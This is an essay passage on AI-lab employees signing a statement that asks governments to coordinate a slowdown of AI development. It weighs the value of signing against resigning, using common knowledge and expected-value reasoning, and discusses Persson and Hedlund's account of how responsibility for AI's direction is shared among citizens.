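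Signing was therefore a much smaller step than resigning, and for many employees it carried little risk. Signers also didn't have to agree on much. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many people were ready to stop work.

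More than a thousand small steps could help bring about an international agreement, which one resignation can't do. An agreement could slow every company at once, so none would have to fall behind by being careful, and it wouldn't depend on hundreds of people giving up their jobs. Stephanie Chan of Google said that competition law makes it harder for companies to arrange a slowdown among themselves, which is one reason to ask a government for help.

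The signatures could also change what employees believe about one another. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in different laboratories and countries all see that the others want to slow down too. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who thinks she alone is worried will probably expect her colleagues to stay whatever she does. If she learns that hundreds of them are worried, she has less reason to treat their choices as fixed.

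Anthropic's 533 signatories were equal to about a tenth of the staff it had two months later. About three times that proportion would have to leave to stop the thousand-researcher project, and none of the signatories promised to leave. Someone who wanted to meet Pinkert's requirement could have offered to stop work if enough others did. The 267 people who signed anonymously contributed less to common knowledge, because their colleagues couldn't tell who they were.

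The inefficacy argument also applies to signing, since one more name on a list of 1,323 seems to change nothing. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that the statement raised the chance of an agreement by 1 in 1,000, and that an agreement would halve a 10% chance of catastrophe. The statement would then prevent 400,000 expected deaths, or about 300 per signature on average. Amodei's name surely counted for far more than most, but an average of 300 lives is a lot for a few minutes' effort.

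One of the signatories, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, as NDTV reported. At its average rate of growth, Anthropic made up for his departure within hours, so any large effect he had probably came from his warning rather than the loss of his work.

In a letter of 4 September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to work together, which they thought was the only thing likely to prevent a catastrophe. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its registration statement, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company can sincerely hold that position while continuing to make its systems more capable.

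By late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI had published the perplexity of its base models over time and asked other companies to do the same, which might let companies check on one another. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a rapid fall would suggest that progress was speeding up. The check would be incomplete because companies also improve their models after training the base model, and somebody would have to verify the numbers.

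### People outside the laboratories

The signatories addressed their request to a government, and governments answer to people who have never worked on AI. In *The future of AI in our hands*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) ask how far ordinary citizens and consumers share responsibility for guiding AI in a good direction. They mean a responsibility to act in future, not blame for what has already happened.

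Persson and Hedlund borrow five principles for assigning responsibility from debates about climate change: effectiveness, equality, desert, need and ability. Desert is usually based on what people have already done, but Persson and Hedlund apply it to people who are creating risks of future harm. That gives more responsibility to those who work on AI than to those who don't. Effectiveness and ability are also reasons to assign responsibility to companies, governments and experts, although the relevant experts may include political scientists and ethicists as well as engineers.

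Persson and Hedlund define need as vulnerability to the effects of AI, and they suggest that more vulnerable people should have more responsibility for AI's direction. They argue that responsibility has to come with influence. An organisation can't reasonably make its board responsible for the finances and then forbid it to make financial decisions. Giving vulnerable people responsibility therefore means giving them a say in how AI develops. Excusing them might seem fairer, since they are already in the most danger, but it could become a pretext for ignoring them.

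In the thousand-researcher project, all 8 billion people are equally vulnerable, but almost none of them can influence it. Since nobody can have a duty to do what she can't, a farmer who has never heard of the project has no duty to stop it. Persson and Hedlund add that abilities can change, and that if there are good reasons for someone to share the responsibility, others should help her become able to. For the project's staff, that might mean telling the public about the 10% risk while there is still time to act on it.

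Persson and Hedlund don't say how much any one person must do, and they accept that the burden on that person matters. A voter who writes to her representative has only a tiny chance of changing the law, but a law could stop every company in the country. She can also write without giving up her salary, and no replacement will undo her work.
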